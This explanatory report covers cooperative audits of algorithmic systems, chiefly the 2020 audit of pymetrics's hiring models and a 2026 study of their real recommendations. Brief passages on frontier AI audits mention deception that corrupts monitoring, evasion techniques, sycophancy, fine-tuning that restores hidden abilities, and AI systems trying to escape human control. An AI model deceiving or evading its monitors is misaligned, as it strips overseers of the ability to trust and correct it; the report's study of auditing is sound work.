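# Auditing algorithmic systems from inside the developer: what researchers gain, what they risk, and how far their influence reaches

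## What does it mean to audit a system together with its developer?

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of whether an algorithmic system does what its makers claim, or whether it causes a specified harm. The system is usually already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, orders a news feed or answers questions. The developer is the company that builds or runs the system. Many audits go ahead without the developer's help, and often without its knowledge. In a cooperative audit, the developer willingly gives outside researchers privileged access to resources such as code, data, internal documents and staff, and the researchers accept conditions in return.

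The flight reservation system SABRE is an early example of why someone might want to audit an algorithm. American Airlines launched it in 1960, and travel agents across the United States came to use it to book flights on many airlines. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so staff at American chose ranking criteria that favoured the airline's own flights. Travel agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. American's president then told Congress that the airline had built the system in order to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. An auditor could have investigated whether SABRE's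 ranking favoured American by running searches, reading the code, or talking to the people who wrote it.

### Outsiders, insiders and invited outsiders

Much algorithm auditing descends from the audit study, a social science experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, one under the name Emily and another under the name Lakisha, and count the replies. The method depends on employers not knowing about the test, since those who know can behave well while it lasts.

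Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying the idea to internet platforms and described five designs. In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. In a noninvasive user audit, they ask ordinary users what they saw or collect it from their screens. This leaves the platform undisturbed, but users' memories are unreliable, and without an experiment it is hard to tell what caused a difference between groups. In a scraping audit, researchers send a platform repeated automated queries, which may breach the platform's terms of service or the US law on unauthorised computer access. In a sock puppet audit, the design closest to the résumé experiment, computer programs pose as users who differ in one respect. This carries similar legal risks and feeds false data into the platform. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer humans take the place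 of the programs. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later set out six methods for regulators, which closely match these five and add the API audit, which uses the interface that a platform provides for other people's programs.

All of these are external audits, which outsiders conduct without privileged access. Sandvig and colleagues expected them to be "inherently oppositional" and thought companies were unlikely to hand over their code unless forced to. They briefly allowed that a "virtuous algorithm provider" might agree to a test to build trust or improve its public relations. Both motives appear in later cooperative audits.

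At the other end, a company's own employees conduct an internal audit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues laid out a process for this that later auditors have borrowed. The auditors first decide what the audit will cover, then map the system, partly by interviewing people with a stake in it. They collect artifacts such as documents and code, run tests, and finally reflect on the results and write them up. Employees can see nearly everything and can raise a problem before a product ships, but they work for the company they are judging. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider internal audit teams too dependent to give credible assurance on their own. They point to the pressure on safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early when a launch date is near.

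Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, introduced the term "cooperative audit" because their own work was neither fully internal nor fully external. They were university researchers who had access to the company's source code and internal manuals. A cooperative audit gives up some of the surprise that the audit study relied on, although auditors can still keep their particular tests secret, as Wilson and colleagues did. It also covers only companies that agree to take part, so a good result is weak evidence about companies that never volunteered.

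### What each kind of access makes testable

The shallowest level is black-box access, in which researchers choose inputs and observe outputs. They can run a standard set of test questions, change one detail of an input at a time, or try to provoke a harmful answer. Outsiders can often get this access without permission, but a developer can expand it, for instance by opening an unreleased version or switching off a safety filter.

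Auditors can query a hiring model to test whether it would score two invented candidates differently, but they need logs and outcome data to learn how many women and men actually passed the screen last year, or which posts a platform's users saw. Much harm is visible only in these records, because it arises from the combination of an algorithm and the data it processes.

With source code, researchers can check whether a safeguard runs every time or only when someone switches it on, and whether a model takes race or sex as an input. But reading code may not settle what it does. Sandvig and colleagues recount how experienced programmers disagreed in public about what the published part of Reddit's ranking code did. In a modern neural network, the code matters less than the internals: the weights (the numbers set in training), the activations (the values the network computes on a given input)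 and the gradients (how the output would shift if an input or weight changed slightly). White-box access means full access to these internals, including the ability to train the model further, and grey-box access means partial access.

Internal documents also give auditors evidence about the developer's conduct. Incident reports, records of decisions and unpublished test results show what staff knew and when, and whether they followed their own policy. An auditor who has read the internal tests can also save effort by focusing on what those tests missed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to such material "outside-the-box" access, and include source code and training data in it. This access is separate from access to the model, so an auditor who has all the weights may still be unable to tell how the developer gathered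 the training data.

Interviews with engineers and managers give auditors information that nobody wrote down. Brundage and colleagues recommend them above all for finding out how decisions are made in practice, rather than how the policy describes them. But interviews provide only testimony, which auditors may be unable to check during a short engagement.

Evaluators get the deepest access by working inside the organisation on a continuing basis. An embedded evaluator, an outsider with access close to an employee's, can watch staff make decisions and ask follow-up questions the next day. They may also come across evidence that someone outside the organisation would not have known to request. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands.

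### Is querying enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a system is not enough to audit it. A system accepts too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures. Queries also test the whole system at once. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the auditor cannot tell whether the model itself is safe or whether a separate filter caught that particular wording. The results depend on who wrote the questions, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. When a query does expose a failure, the auditor learns little about its cause, so the main remedy is to train the model on the bad examples and hope that it also improves on similar cases.

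Access to the internals changes what an auditor can do about each of these. With gradients, the auditor can calculate which change to an input will push the system towards failure, instead of hunting for it by trial and error. Further training on a small number of examples can bring back abilities that safety training had merely hidden. Casper and colleagues also give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of pandering to its user. Suppose the worry is that it answers conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, an auditor can only pile up conversations in which no pandering occurred. With the internals, the auditor can try to train a simple classifier to read the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier cannot do it, the model probably does not register the information it would need in order to pander. (Or the classifier was too weak: Casper and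 colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect.)

The argument is based on a survey of research techniques, not on a comparison of audits with different levels of access to the same system. Several of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and so would benefit from better access. The reasoning could still be right, but how much more a real audit finds with deeper access is still largely unmeasured.

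*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by contrast, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because outputs are concrete evidence about the system under audit and show how it would behave in use. The same test also works whatever the system's internal design, and it carries less risk than deeper access, which leaves open when deeper access is needed. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough for a rigorous audit. The Reddit quarrel supports both, because the people who investigated that code made progress by feeding data into it and watching the result.

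By January 2026, the discussion had moved on from whether to grant more access and was now about how much confidence each amount of access gives. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What could still escape the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system; a little internal information; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
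| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas nobody sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full internals; authority to examine any system or decision; continuing access to safety communications | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
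| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice of the time at the first level and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, run from $300,000–600,000 for a first-level audit to several million dollars a year for the upper two levels. The final column is the most useful for a reader of audits because it shows that auditors at the first two levels assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so a clean report may rule out carelessness but not fraud. This paper also has authors from organisations that conduct evaluations.

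### What each side gives and gets

A developer that opens its files to researchers risks leaking trade secrets and personal data, and an AI company may also hold details that criminals could use. In exchange, the developer hopes to gain credibility and perhaps a diagnosis it can act on. The researchers get evidence they could not obtain otherwise. In return, they agree to confidentiality and to a scope, which is the list of questions, products and data that the audit will cover. Confidentiality restricts what they can disclose, and they may never learn of a problem that falls outside the scope.

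A few contract terms set most of the bargain between researchers and developer. One is the non-disclosure agreement, a promise to keep specified information secret. How much it covers matters more than whether there is one. Wilson and colleagues worked under one that covered source code, data and internal manuals but left them free to publish unflattering results.

A data use agreement states what researchers may do with a company's data and who controls publication. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to define what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, and when the developer may widen, narrow or withdraw access. They also want independent mediation for disputes. The clause on withdrawal matters because researchers who can lose their data halfway through a study have a reason not to annoy the company.

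A redaction right is a developer's power to remove non-public information from a report before publication. Two 2026 documents from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much its terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their text or vetoed all of it, though it did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

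Responsible disclosure, a custom from cybersecurity, delays publication without cutting any findings. Researchers report a flaw privately to the company and wait a fixed period before publishing, while the company repairs it. Wilson and colleagues agreed to wait 30 days.

Confidentiality can also extend well beyond the report, and people who know a company from the inside may be less free to talk about it than outsiders are. METR (2026) describes staff using animal codenames for unreleased models, even when everyone in the conversation knows which company is meant. Under METR's policy, they may base comments about AI developers only on public information. The policy also lists confirming that METR does *not* have access to something as an easy mistake, because if staff deny having access once, their silence the next time suggests that METR has it.

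Developers sometimes fund the audit as well. Wilson and colleagues' university received the developer's payment as a grant. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

### Three engagements

Three engagements have left a fuller public record than most. In 2020 Wilson and colleagues, then mostly at Northeastern University, examined the software of pymetrics, a start-up that screens job applicants through games. Around the 2020 US election, academics studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram in partnership with Meta, which held the data. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

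METR is a nonprofit, not a university, and gets most of its funding from donations. Its work belongs with the two academic cases because it involves a deeper version of the same arrangement. Outsiders see confidential evidence, accept limits on what they may publish, and ask the public to rely on their conclusions.

"Audit" may not be the right word for that work. An audit needs a claim or a standard to check against, and pymetrics had supplied one by promising that every model it released would pass a particular numerical test of fairness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI companies have done anything comparable. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute,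 and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. METR's titles for its two documents on Anthropic use the more modest words "review" and "assessment".

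## What did researchers learn by examining a hiring company's code and staff?

pymetrics, the start-up that screened job applicants through games, promised employers that it would release no model unless men and women, and people of different races, passed it at similar rates. In December 2019 its chief executive, Frida Polli, told Fortune (2019) that the company was close to engaging an outside expert to audit the system and planned to publish the results by the following summer. It engaged four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston, led by Christo Wilson, who had already audited Google, Uber, Amazon and several job sites.

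Two accounts of their work are public. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, their report to the company, is by the four auditors alone (Wilson, Mislove and two colleagues). The later peer-reviewed paper by Wilson and colleagues has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including Polli. It states that the company's staff contributed to the background and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The two accounts agree except on one point about missing data.

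### From twelve games to a recommendation

When an employer signed up, a job analyst from pymetrics asked what the job involved and how the employer judged performance. The employer then picked its high performers in that job, usually 50 to 100 people, and had them play twelve games adapted from psychological experiments. Nobody won or lost these games. The software recorded how each person played as a set of measurements, 64 of them in the code the auditors read.

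These employees formed the "in group". A data scientist at pymetrics drew an "out group" from the company's database of past players to represent likely applicants. The data scientist then trained a support vector machine, a standard technique that looks for a boundary between two sets of examples, to tell the groups apart. Applicants whose play resembled that of the high performers got high scores.

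An employer whose best-rated staff are mostly white men could easily end up with a model that favours white men. To catch this, pymetrics kept a third set of people out of the training. This "bias group" typically held more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their sex and race, in equal proportions from each category. The company's software searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well and passed the different groups in this set at similar rates. If it found none, the analyst could go back to the employer and reconsider which employees to use as examples.

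By default, applicants at or above the 70th percentile were "Highly Recommended", those between the 50th and 70th were "Recommended", and the rest were "Not Recommended". Employers could choose other cut-offs.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination in hiring. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race or sex. Disparate impact means using a procedure that looks neutral but produces substantially different results for different groups. To detect the second kind, pymetrics used the impact ratio:

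impact ratio = a group's pass rate ÷ the pass rate of the group that passes most often

If 60% of men and 51% of women pass, the ratio for women is 51 ÷ 60, or 0.85. When there were more than two groups, pymetrics used the lowest ratio, and a model failed if that ratio was below 0.8.

The ratio depends on the cut-off score the employer chooses. If 52% of one group and 48% of another score above the 50th percentile, the ratio is 0.92. If only 34% and 26% score above the 70th percentile, the ratio drops to 0.76, so the same model would pass at the lower cut-off and fail at the higher one. pymetrics said that it therefore tested every finished model at both cut-offs.

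The 0.8 threshold comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which were still part of the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024). Under this "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher ratio. A higher ratio can still count as evidence if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice, and a lower one may not count if it is based on very few applicants.

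The rule's standing has weakened since the audit. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The EEOC has also sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The auditors' findings about the code are unaffected, but they had agreed not to question pymetrics's choice of fairness measure partly because regulators had proposed it, and that reason would be weaker today.

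### The terms

Northeastern and pymetrics signed a contract in March 2020 for a project due to run until 31 July. Wilson later published the contract, together with the work plan, the budget and a non-compete agreement in which he promised not to take a job with any of pymetrics's competitors. Readers can therefore check the terms, which is rare for an audit of this kind.

Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid the university $104,465, and Wilson's own list of grants, *Funding*, gives the same sum. The money came in three equal instalments: at signing, at the end of April, and within 30 days of the project's end. The final report was due within 60 days of the project's end. This timetable allowed the last payment to arrive before the report without guaranteeing it, but Wilson and colleagues state that they did receive all the money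 before they delivered any findings. (The summary of their report describes the payments as "up-front", which is a little generous, since a third of the money fell due after the research was supposed to be over.)

The auditors had hesitated to take money because payment would raise legitimate doubts about their objectivity. They accepted it for two reasons. If only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, which would exclude academics and journalists without a neutral source of funds. Graduate students also did part of the work, and the auditors thought it exploitative to expect skilled labour for nothing. After consulting other researchers, they had the money go to the university as a grant, which put an institution between them and the company. These precautions stopped pymetrics from withholding the fee over a bad result but did not address subtler pressures,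 such as the hope of further work.

The contract strongly favoured the auditors on publication. The university had "full and final editorial control" over its reports, and pymetrics could distribute the final report but not edit it or otherwise limit what the researchers published about their results. The company could see any publication 30 days before submission. If the draft contained negative findings, it could use that time to start repairs and have the auditors describe them in the text. The company could not have used this process to remove a flaw from the report, but readers might have learned of the flaw only alongside the fix.

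The confidentiality terms covered only code, data and manuals. They gave pymetrics a narrow redaction right, under which Northeastern University had to remove proprietary information "as identified by Sponsor". pymetrics used it once, to remove the report's detailed description of how it trained its models. The auditors marked the gap and referred readers to a less detailed version in the joint paper. The university could use the company's data only for the project and had to delete it within 24 hours of the completion date, so other researchers cannot rerun the tests on the auditors' copy.

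The auditors tried to keep their methods secret from the company. In early meetings they asked only general questions, and when they needed technical help or another dataset, they did not explain why. By their account, pymetrics knew that an audit was under way, which part of the product it covered, and that it might use made-up data. The published work plan shows that the company knew somewhat more. It describes experiments in which the auditors would train models on groups that were entirely or 90% white men, and they went on to run attacks of this sort. The plan does not include their tests of missing data, so those tests are a better example of a surprise inspection.

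### What pymetrics showed them

The auditors began with a day of meetings and demonstrations with pymetrics staff. These were planned for the company's offices but took place remotely because of the pandemic, as Wilson explains in *Algorithm Audits*. Staff gave the auditors a technical overview of the product and a guide to its fairness tests. The company also showed both documents to prospective customers who signed a non-disclosure agreement, so they were confidential but not especially candid. Neither account of the audit mentions incident reports or records of past decisions.

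Most of the evidence came from eight Jupyter notebooks, which are files that combine code, its results and written comments, and that users run step by step. Data scientists at pymetrics started each client's project from the same template and filled it in as they went, so a completed notebook is a fairly full record of how they built a model.

| Notebooks | What they were | How they were selected |
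|---|---|---|
| 1 | The blank template | The company's standard starting point |
| 5 | Completed projects from the previous six months | pymetrics drew them at random |
| 1 | A recent project whose client wanted extensive changes to the fairness test | Picked for that reason; the auditors do not say by whom |
| 1 | A completed project with all its training and testing data | The auditors do not say how |

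The auditors spent most of their time on the last of these because it was the only one they could rerun. It held real players' results, with names removed, and the demographic details some players had volunteered. The in-depth tests therefore cover only one model for one client.

The auditors did all their work on a virtual machine, a rented computer in Amazon's cloud that pymetrics set up and paid for. This eased the company's fears of a leak, but the machine had too little memory for the larger versions of some methods the auditors wanted to compare. After finishing their analysis, they watched a pymetrics data scientist train, test and deploy a model, and saw that the process matched the notebooks they had studied.

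### Could a biased model get out?

The auditors asked five questions, the most basic of which was whether the code carried out the fairness test that the company's documents described. They read the code by hand and found that it did. It correctly calculated the impact ratio for all seven groups that the EEOC's categories required, two by sex and five by race or ethnicity, and the notebook showed the data scientist the results several times along the way.

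The researchers also asked whether the models used race or sex as an input, which could amount to disparate treatment. They did not. The finished model scored applicants on gameplay alone, and the training data contained no obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. Demographic information still influenced which model was chosen. Before training, the notebook showed the data scientist how each game measurement correlated with race and sex, and let them drop the obviously biased ones. The automatic search then favoured combinations with smaller gaps between groups.

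For their third question, the auditors imagined a dishonest employer that wanted pymetrics's approval for biased hiring and could manipulate the in group however it liked. It might submit only white men, for example, or have one employee play the games 50 times and present the results as those of 50 people. Wilson and colleagues built datasets like these and ran them through the notebook. Sometimes the search found no model that met the four-fifths rule, and the process stopped. Other times it produced a compliant model despite the skewed data. The attack failed in both cases because every path through the notebook included the fairness test. The auditors considered their imaginary client unrealistically powerful, since a real one would also have had to deceive the job analyst.

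Their fourth question was about pymetrics's own staff. They found that the code could stop a client from getting a biased model through, but could not stop an employee from doing so. Nothing in the notebook prevented a data scientist from training a model, skipping the fairness test and uploading the model to the live system. The live system did not repeat the test on uploaded models, because the company assumed that its data scientists were trustworthy.

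The company relied on a manual procedure instead. Before releasing a model, the data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copy in figures such as each group's pass rate, and explain in writing any significant departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist. pymetrics could have automated much of this but chose not to, to make staff review and justify their work. The auditors thought the procedure gave "a reasonable level of assurance". Careless mistakes would be hard to miss, and releasing a biased model on purpose would take two people acting together.

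This finding depended most on inside access. An outsider allowed to query a live model could have measured its impact ratio and found nothing wrong, but could not have known that the next model might be released untested. Someone with only the code would have seen that the software lacked a barrier, but not that the company had one on paper. The auditors needed both the code and an explanation of how staff worked around it.

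Their judgement, however, concerns only the design of the procedure. They do not report comparing completed checklists with the models that went live, or looking for cases in which a reviewer had sent a model back. They also did not press the company to add an automatic check. They wrote that building one into the notebook would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, because data scientists need the freedom to adjust models by hand. That reasoning is fair for the notebook but less convincing for the live system, which could in principle have run the standard test on each model it received.

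### Missing data

Last, the researchers asked whether an assumption in how pymetrics prepared its data could make the fairness test misleading. They concentrated on missing values, which occur when players skip games or lose their internet connection. The model requires a number in every position, so pymetrics filled each gap with the median, the middle value among all players. This could distort the results if one group has more gaps than another or plays differently.

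Both problems were present. The bias group for the complete project contained 10,786 people, and about a quarter of them lacked at least one measurement. Black players tended to be missing more measurements than other players. The groups also played differently. Between 30% and 47% of the measurements differed significantly between men and women, depending on the statistical test, and 18% to 33% of the comparisons between racial and ethnic groups showed a significant difference. The company therefore filled in more guesses for Black players than for others, and it based those guesses on the population as a whole.

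To test how bad the guesses were, the auditors took the 8,120 players with complete records, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values at random, and used seven methods to fill them in. The median was the least accurate, and the most accurate was a decision tree, which estimates a missing value from the player's other results through a series of yes-or-no splits.

To check whether poor guesses about the missing data had changed the outcome, the researchers repeated the fairness test on the company's original model, filling the gaps with each of the better methods. The model still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, including pymetrics' defaults of the 50th and 70th. They concluded that the missing data, though unevenly spread, had not produced a false pass. An employer using a cut-off above the 80th percentile could not rely on this result in the same way.

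Finally, they trained new models on data filled in by each method, to see whether pymetrics could do better. In their own report, the auditors wrote that the decision-tree version was the fairest overall but found only 68% of the high performers, compared with 75% for the original. Another method, called extra trees, found 77% with about the same fairness. The auditors suggested that it might be the best choice, but warned that the result might not hold for other clients' data. In the joint paper, however, Wilson and colleagues write that they could find no model that outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance, and they leave out the figures "for brevity". The improvement was tiny and came from one dataset, so perhaps they decided it was not worth claiming. Still, the version with company co-authors is more flattering to pymetrics, and readers can notice the difference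 only because the auditors also published their own report.

### What they had to take on trust

The fairness test's reliability depends on how well the bias group represents real applicants, which the auditors could not examine directly. The group contained only people who had played the games before and had agreed to state their race and sex. pymetrics reported that over 75% of players agreed to state them, but if some groups of players were more reluctant than others, the test's results might be misleading.

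The company had noticed this problem and gave the auditors an internal study of it. Four clients had shared demographic records for about 40,000 applicants, and pymetrics could match roughly 5,600 of them to its players. People were more willing to reveal their details to pymetrics than to the employers, and this was consistent across groups. According to separate figures, the players came from 191 countries, about 40% of them from the United States, and the company had built models for 16 of 23 major categories of occupation. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, but the evidence came from the company. The work plan proposed that they query the database themselves to verify that pymetrics drew its samples at random; the published results do not report such a check.

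pymetrics said that it also tested models again after release, using the people who had actually applied, and replaced any that failed. This would catch many errors caused by an unrepresentative bias group. The auditors did not check that it happened, and outside researchers examined the results for real applicants only in a 2026 study.

The auditors assumed that the documents, code and data they received were the ones pymetrics really used. They said they had no reason to doubt this, given how much the company had let them publish. The live demonstration partly supports the assumption. It would have revealed whether the company had handed over the wrong code by mistake, but a company that wanted to deceive the auditors could have staged it. Pymetrics also drew five notebooks at random, and a deceptive company could have rigged that draw, because the auditors had no independent list of projects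 to draw from.

With these reservations, the auditors declared that pymetrics had passed. Their verdict applies to the company's standard process in the summer of 2020. It does not extend to customised models, and Wilson and colleagues note that some clients could have the four-fifths rule replaced with a different measure. The auditors also left several matters out of scope, including whether the games predict job performance.

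Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, argued in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that reports from companies like pymetrics do not qualify as audits, because the field lacks agreed standards. The auditors did have a clear numerical claim to check, but no outside rule set how many projects to sample, who should choose them, or how much to verify before saying "passed". They had to settle all of that with the company they were auditing.

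## What did that audit leave out, and what did later data show?

The 2020 audit found that pymetrics's standard process checked models against the four-fifths rule before release. The company and the auditors had agreed in advance to exclude several other questions. In 2026, other researchers reported what the company's models had recommended for millions of real applicants, and their results show how much some of those omissions mattered.

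### The questions that both sides set aside

The auditors promised not to dispute pymetrics's fairness measure, the four-fifths rule, because US regulators had proposed it and the company considered it the best fit for its business. They also accepted pymetrics's practice of testing for bias only after training a model. Some methods correct for bias earlier, but they need the race and sex of every employee in the training data, which employers may be unwilling to share. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that using the four-fifths rule may put legal compliance ahead of other ideas of fairness. One such idea is that a score should predict job performance equally well for every group. A model that picked out strong male candidates but chose among the women at random could satisfy the four-fifths rule and still fail this standard.

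The audit also excluded intersectional groups, which combine categories, such as Black women or Asian men. A model can recommend women and Black applicants at acceptable rates overall while recommending few Black women. The auditors left these groups out because the EEOC did not treat them as protected categories. Wilson and colleagues write that pymetrics was interested in examining them but saw a legal difficulty. The company sometimes makes its models less accurate to meet the regulators' standard, and doing so for a standard outside the regulations could create grounds for a dispute. That explains why pymetrics might not adjust its models for intersectional groups, but it is a weaker reason for not measuring the gaps. Still, a company that measures a gap and leaves it in place creates evidence that could be used against it.

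The auditors also did not ask whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their competence as computer scientists. pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they urged it to publish the results. The omission matters legally as well as scientifically. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* explains that, under the Uniform Guidelines, a developer accused of discriminatory effects can defend its tool by showing that it is predictive. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

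The last major exclusion was the company's retesting of models after deployment. The auditors gave no reason for this except that they had limited the audit to the company's claims about models before release. Their paper calls the retesting continuous in one place and annual in another. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) still promised "frequent checks" after deployment, because the mix of applicants can strongly affect the results.

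Brookings judged the audit much more thorough than one commissioned by HireVue, another hiring vendor, but noted that the auditors had not disclosed specific bias statistics for finished models. The joint paper does chart impact ratios for the one model the auditors could rerun. Brookings also recommended that auditors examine intersectional groups even where the law does not require it.

### What the models recommended

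*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022, starting well before the audit and ending after it. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, here those of a single vendor.

The study compared applicants the models recommended with those they did not. It treated not being recommended as close to a rejection, because each position drew about 2,400 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. The researchers did not know whom the employers interviewed or hired.

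Only 40.2% of applicants had reported their race, compared with the 75% response rate that pymetrics had given the auditors. The two figures may be compatible, since employers decide whether pymetrics can collect this information, and some may have refused.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, the models passed, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same conclusion from an earlier pooled analysis. But the federal guidelines apply to each job separately. If a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still match.

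### How pooling hides a gap

An invented example with two positions shows how this can happen with less extreme numbers.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | 300 of 500 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70, for Black applicants |
| Position B | 250 of 500 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 0.91, for White applicants |
| Both together | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 207 of 400 (51.75%) | 0.94, for Black applicants |

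Position A fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin. Position B slightly favours Black applicants, and three times as many of them applied there as to position A, so it largely determines their combined rate. Pooling the two positions raises the ratio to 0.94, which no longer shows the problem at position A.

A low ratio could also be due to chance, especially when few people have applied. Bommasani and colleagues therefore counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested significance with this formula:

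z = gap between the two pass rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the pass rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. If a model treated both groups alike, z would be at least 1.96 or at most −1.96 only about 5% of the time. For position A, p is 342 ÷ 600, or 0.57, and the divisor is about 0.054. The gap is 0.18, so z is about 3.3, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. For the pooled figures, z is about 1.1.

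### Position by position

The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. This left 772 of the original 1,746 positions where they could test for adverse impact on Black applicants.

Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, because about one in 20 will look significant by chance even if no real gap exists. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that no more than about 5% of the flagged results should be false alarms. The correction reduced the number of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 (17.6%) to 82 (10.62%).

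| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Two accounts of the study misquote these figures. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies the 10.62% to all "jobs in the dataset", which would mean about 185 positions instead of 82. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, presents the 25.87% as a share of people, but it is a share of applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of the 82 positions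 was higher, at 30.70%.

The share of Black applicants who lost a recommendation because of the gap is a different figure from either percentage. In the invented example, 100 of the 400 Black applicants, or 25%, applied to position A. If the model had recommended them at the White rate of 60%, it would have recommended 18 more, or 4.5% of the 400. Bommasani and colleagues made the same calculation for the real data. If the models had recommended Black applicants to the 82 positions at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended, or 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants. The shortfall for Asian applicants was larger in number, at 29,320 applications, because far more of them applied.

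The study also covered the intersectional groups that the 2020 audit had excluded. Adverse impact on women as a whole was rare, at 1.75% of positions. But 43.84% of applications from Black women and 35.43% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact on their group. Both figures are higher than the 25.87% for Black applicants overall, perhaps partly because comparing more groups tends to raise the highest pass rate, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

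Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total harm, because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race and could not test positions where too few people had reported it. That is reasonable for the number of people affected. The percentages are less certain, since applicants who report their race may play the games differently from those who do not, which could make the percentages too high or too low.

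### Do the two studies conflict?

The audit and the later study can both be right because they measured different things. The auditors examined whether the company's code tested models on a balanced group of past players before release. Bommasani and colleagues examined the recommendations that real applicants received. A model can pass on the test group and fail on real applicants if the people who apply for a particular job play differently from that group. The auditors had warned of this and could not rule it out.

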